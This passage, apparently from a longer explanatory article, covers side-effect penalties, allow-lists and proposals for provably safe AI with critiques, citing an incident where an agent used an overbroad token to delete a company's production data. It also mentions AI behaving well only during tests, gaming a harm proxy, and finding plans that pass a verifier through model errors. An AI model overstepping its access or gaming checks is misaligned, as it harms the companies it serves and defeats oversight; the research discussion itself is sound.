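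Preserving everyone's goals can also block useful changes. An agent that repairs a security hole takes away an attacker's ability to steal data, which counts against the repair unless the attacker's goals have no weight.

### Penalising lost options

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced, does away with the list of goals. It penalises an agent for every state that it could have reached by doing nothing for now, but can't reach after acting. A simple version, without the original's allowance for how long each state takes to reach, is:

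penalty(*s*) = (1/*N*) × number of states reachable from the baseline but not from *s*

Here *N* is the number of states, and the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β times the penalty, where β sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the storage agent can make, move, restore and delete backups, and can delete the volume. There are six states if we ignore V when there is no backup. The agent starts with live data and no backup.

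| Plan | What remains | States still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Live data | 5 | 0 |
| Make backup, delete volume | Nothing | 1 | 4/6 |
| Make backup, move it, delete volume | Backup elsewhere | 5 | 0 |

The careful plan receives no penalty because the agent can restore the data and return to any earlier state. The reckless plan receives a high penalty, even though no rule forbids data loss.

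The method can even penalize the move to a public server, although nobody listed exposure as a harm. Adding the fact E doubles the number of states to 12. Assuming that nobody can recall a copy once outsiders can get it, 10 states are reachable from the start, but only five are reachable after the move, because the data can't become private again. The penalty is therefore 5/12, but it would be zero if the state didn't include E.

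The penalty's weakness is that it counts every lost state equally. If E is instead the fact "the agent has emailed the staff about this job", sending the email also makes five of 12 states unreachable, because nobody can unsend it. The email therefore has the same penalty as publishing the customers' data. If the task is worth 1 and β is 3, a plan that includes the email is worth 1 − 3 × 5/12 = −0.25, so the agent does nothing, which is worth 0. A smaller β would allow the email, but it would also reduce the penalty for publishing the data by the same amount.

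*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. It measures how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over goals *i* of | *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing) |

*Qᵢ* is how well the agent could do on goal *i* from then on. The bars mean gains count as much as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power. Suppose there are ten extra goals, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 otherwise. An agent that can achieve two of them finds a token for the company's whole cloud account, and can then achieve nine. Picking up the token has a penalty of 7, before the agent has deleted anything. This might have discouraged the PocketOS agent at an earlier step. But the rule also penalises an agent for gaining abilities its user wants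 it to have, such as restoring a database.

The penalty's effect also depends on what the agent's position is compared with. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, a problem that Klassen and colleagues quote from earlier work. For example, if a colleague were about to retire an old volume, the storage agent could reduce its penalty by stopping them. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, in a way that doesn't create this incentive. They leave worlds with random outcomes and the choice of future tasks to later work.

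An agent that preserves only its own options may still take away other people's. After the deletion at PocketOS, for instance, Railway's staff could still restore the data, but PocketOS, their customer, couldn't. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises methods that count only the agent's own future abilities, and adds a reward that depends on how well others in the same environment can expect to do.

### Listing what is allowed

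A deny-list lets the agent do anything that isn't on it, while an allow-list blocks anything that isn't on it, as the permission systems from AWS and NVIDIA do by default. Backward checking works with either. With an allow-list, the forbidden set is every state that isn't on the list.

For the storage agent, an allow-list might let L, K and V change, require that the company always have a copy of the data, and require every other fact to keep its starting value. If the state includes E, publishing the backup makes E true, so the checker rejects the plan even though nobody thought about public servers. If the agent also needs to send an email, the checker blocks it until someone adds that action to the list.

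If a deny-list leaves something out, harm can get through and the company may find out only afterwards, whereas a gap in an allow-list usually blocks some useful work, which someone will notice and complain about. This is a strong argument for allow-lists wherever mistakes would be serious and the agent's job is narrow. PocketOS's token was for managing domains. If it had allowed only that, the deletion would have failed, even if nobody had thought about volumes or backups.

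Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says customers could restrict a token to one project, or to one environment within it, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. People who find an allow-list inconvenient tend to grant broad permissions, and a broad enough allow-list gives no more protection than a short deny-list.

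Allow-lists suit open-ended work less well. A coding agent may need thousands of different commands in a week, and its user can't approve each kind in advance. Adding an action to the list also means judging all its effects acceptable. If the list includes "move backup" and its author didn't consider where the backup might go, the agent is allowed to move it to the public server. An allow-list of actions therefore doesn't prevent harm that depends on a fact missing from the state. It also doesn't stop harm from building up, since an agent with permission to delete one old backup can use that permission 29 times.

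A company can also make mistakes reversible, so that less depends on the list being complete. Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a call to the API deleted it at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays deleting the backups. According to a reply in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, it is also separating backups from volumes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the term "environment shaping" for changes to an agent's surroundings that prevent side effects.

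In the storage example, deleting the volume no longer leads straight to the forbidden set, because the delay means the data is lost only if nobody intervenes for 48 hours. This protects against deletions that no rule anticipated, by people as well as by agents. It doesn't prevent an outage in the meantime, and it doesn't keep people from copying a backup on a public server, which may happen within minutes.

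## The proposal to require proofs of safety from advanced AI

The agents described so far have had narrow jobs, such as changing bookings or looking after a disk. Some researchers want to apply the same kind of check to far more capable AI systems, and to deploy them only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed version of this proposal.

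They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do great harm. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A long run without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a self-driving car that averages one serious failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without any. And a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

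### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate the possible effects where it can.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public decides together how much risk to allow.
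- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it won't. A weaker version estimates such a bound and gets closer to it with more computing time.

The AI can remain a black box if a verifier checks everything the AI proposes to do. Searching backward from a set of forbidden outcomes is one way to build a verifier.

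Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
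| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI, from parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
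| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains untested |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Under the proposal, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Soteria, for example, would be at level 9 for its proofs but at level 3 for its rules, which cover only limited properties. The robot filter that learned about spilled sweets from recordings has a world model at level 1.

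### The claim that only proof is enough

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match human experts at any task. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful, malicious AI may well find.

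This argument works for a computer that behaves exactly as described. Even then, a proof may exist that nobody has found, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. For a device in the physical world, the axioms have to describe the device and its surroundings, and a proof rules out violations only within that description. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

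Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to hardware. Their plan has three steps:

1. An AI discovers an algorithm, perhaps by training a neural network.
2. An AI turns the algorithm into ordinary code and attaches a proof that the code meets a specification chosen by people.
3. The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run the code if the check fails.

DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips would require such proofs before operating, so a terrorist planning to release a virus would face a barrier at every stage. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration of the second step. A program extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code, and his team used Dafny to prove that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He also proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds.

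Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge several gaps in their proposal. They say nobody has a practical way to bound the errors that come from treating a physical device as a computation, and they would also like proof that a device detects every physically possible attack on it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, with £59 million. ARIA (2025) described the programme's aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

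The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. Theorists and programmers would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine of these teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

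ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives as a reason that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, adds in that month's revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

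The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and to demonstrate them in cybersecurity. ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It is also accepting further proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The new teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

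Most of the results so far are groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, several of them closed, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA doesn't list a working gatekeeper among its results, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

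ARIA stopped before trying to build a gatekeeper, so its change of plan isn't evidence that one would fail technically. The change does count against any proposal that depends on everyone agreeing to use gatekeepers. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the related objection that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those building generally capable AI.

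### Modelling the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson (not the Dickson who commented on Greenlight) argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about advanced AI in the physical world any time soon. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

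Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson says a program would have to simulate a new virus and a human body over several years to predict exactly whether the virus would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The program would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Google scientists spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

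A reader commented under Dickson's post that a useful proof could answer a much narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the human body. It would still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

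Another reply is that a model can be conservative instead of exact. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Suppose nobody near a robot arm moves faster than 2 m/s, and the arm needs half a second to stop. A person can then move at most 1 m while it stops. Without predicting where anyone will go, the arm can be kept safe if it starts braking whenever someone comes within 1 m of the space it could sweep through before stopping.

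This works because distance and speed limit what a person can do to the arm, but nothing similar limits what people can do with a chatbot's advice. If the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, every answer can lead to some harmful outcome, so the checker must reject them all. To approve any answer, the checker needs narrower assumptions about people, and those are hard to justify.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But an attacker needs to understand only one route that works. An AI could therefore know enough to break into one power station without anyone having a model good enough to prove the whole grid secure, which would require ruling out every route of attack.

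An older objection is that the physics might be wrong. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. That helps reviewers challenge the assumptions, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

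### Defining harm

Dickson's next objection concerns the specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so it's unclear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid it. The developer also can't know who will see a chatbot's answer, or whose mind to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail when a capable AI optimises for it. For example, if the specification measured harm by the number of complaints, an AI could satisfy it by making complaints difficult to submit. These problems are in addition to translation errors and harms that nobody listed.

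The best reply is again to narrow the question. It's fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that a chip stops working after a certain date. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the safety of a whole system can be easier to define than the correctness of its parts. An engineer may be unable to define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but can still require the car not to hit one.

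### Bounds on the probability of harm

Dickson says that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. That is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of failure. They give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

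(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is about 99% for 10,000 steps but 37% for a million. An operator can therefore get a stronger guarantee by approving the system for a short period and then verifying it again. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over.

The difficulty is estimating ε. When an AI searches for plans that the verifier will accept, it may find plans that pass because the model is wrong, as happened with the simulated car's learned policy when the model wrongly predicted a jump to safety. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be too low.

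### Proofs that are easier to check than to find

The AI that writes a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one may take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines long and whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could use such proofs to verify each other's systems without much trust, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties.

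Dickson objects that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the proof but not whether it describes the machine they received, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. He concludes that the proofs would have to come with intensive, continuous physical inspections. Ammann accepts the problem and lists it among the programme's open questions, suggesting that cryptography and secure supply chains might help.

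### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most uses. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI is quickly making it easier to write software with proofs of correctness. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for between 27% and 82% of the tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

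*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists larger projects, including a new bound that an AI system found on its own in a longstanding problem about the zeta function, and a 91,000-line verified library about gaps between prime numbers. The paper concludes that at the speed AI works, machine verification is essential to productivity rather than extra overhead. This conclusion rests mainly on one specialist's experience, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

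These results greatly weaken the objection that proofs take too much work to produce. They do less to answer objections about the specification and the world model. A mathematical theorem needs no world model, because the axioms and definitions fully determine what it refers to. Its statement is also usually much shorter than its proof, so people can examine it closely. The benchmark gave the models their specifications, so the 82% doesn't measure how well they choose what to prove.

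Even the zlib theorem does not guarantee compression. A program that copies every file unchanged, and "decompresses" it by copying it again, would satisfy the theorem. In the storage example, the proof takes only a few lines, and nobody at PocketOS would have learned from faster proof search that the backups were on the volume.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that none of the approaches in its 38 studies combined soundness, completeness, scalability, a reliable link between formulas and what they refer to, and preserved usefulness. Making proofs easier to produce mostly helps with scalability. Ammann says that as people write fewer of the proofs, trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit more carefully.

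AI might also improve the specifications and models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a specification or to find cases where two versions disagree, as Acar and Goldweber did with security rules. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but expects no major help with modelling before superintelligence, because experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. He made that forecast in 2024, and ARIA has since found that AI progressed faster than ARIA had projected. Dickson's point that a proof covers only the model doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

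### Evidence that both sides could accept

The two sides agree on much about software. Dickson expects code verification to remain worthwhile for AI systems, and ARIA is now concentrating on it. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA funded verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break into it. This is good evidence that verification can keep intruders out, but it doesn't show that the helicopter won't crash.

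ARIA's attack tests could add to this evidence if each proof comes with a list of its assumptions. In August, for example, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 prevents programs from learning information without authorisation on a common type of processor, and it links to the proof's assumptions. If attackers get in by violating a listed assumption, the proof may be correct but too narrow, but if they get in while every assumption holds, the proof or its checker is faulty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes judging formal evidence by similar standards, including whether the proof is sound and how well the verified model matches the real system.

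For physical systems, Dickson's main evidence is that no deployed machine has the kind of guarantee that advocates promise. A DNA synthesiser or drone with a published bound on its failure rate would be a direct test. Ten failures in the first 1,000 uses would discredit a claimed bound of one in a million, but supporting that bound with 95% confidence would take about three million independent uses without a failure.

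A runtime monitor could provide evidence sooner by recording how often the world model's predictions are wrong, both in ordinary operation and when a capable AI is searching for plans the verifier will accept. If the error rate stays low in both cases, the advocates' bounds become more credible. If it rises once the AI starts searching, the critics are right that the model is not precise enough for the guarantee.
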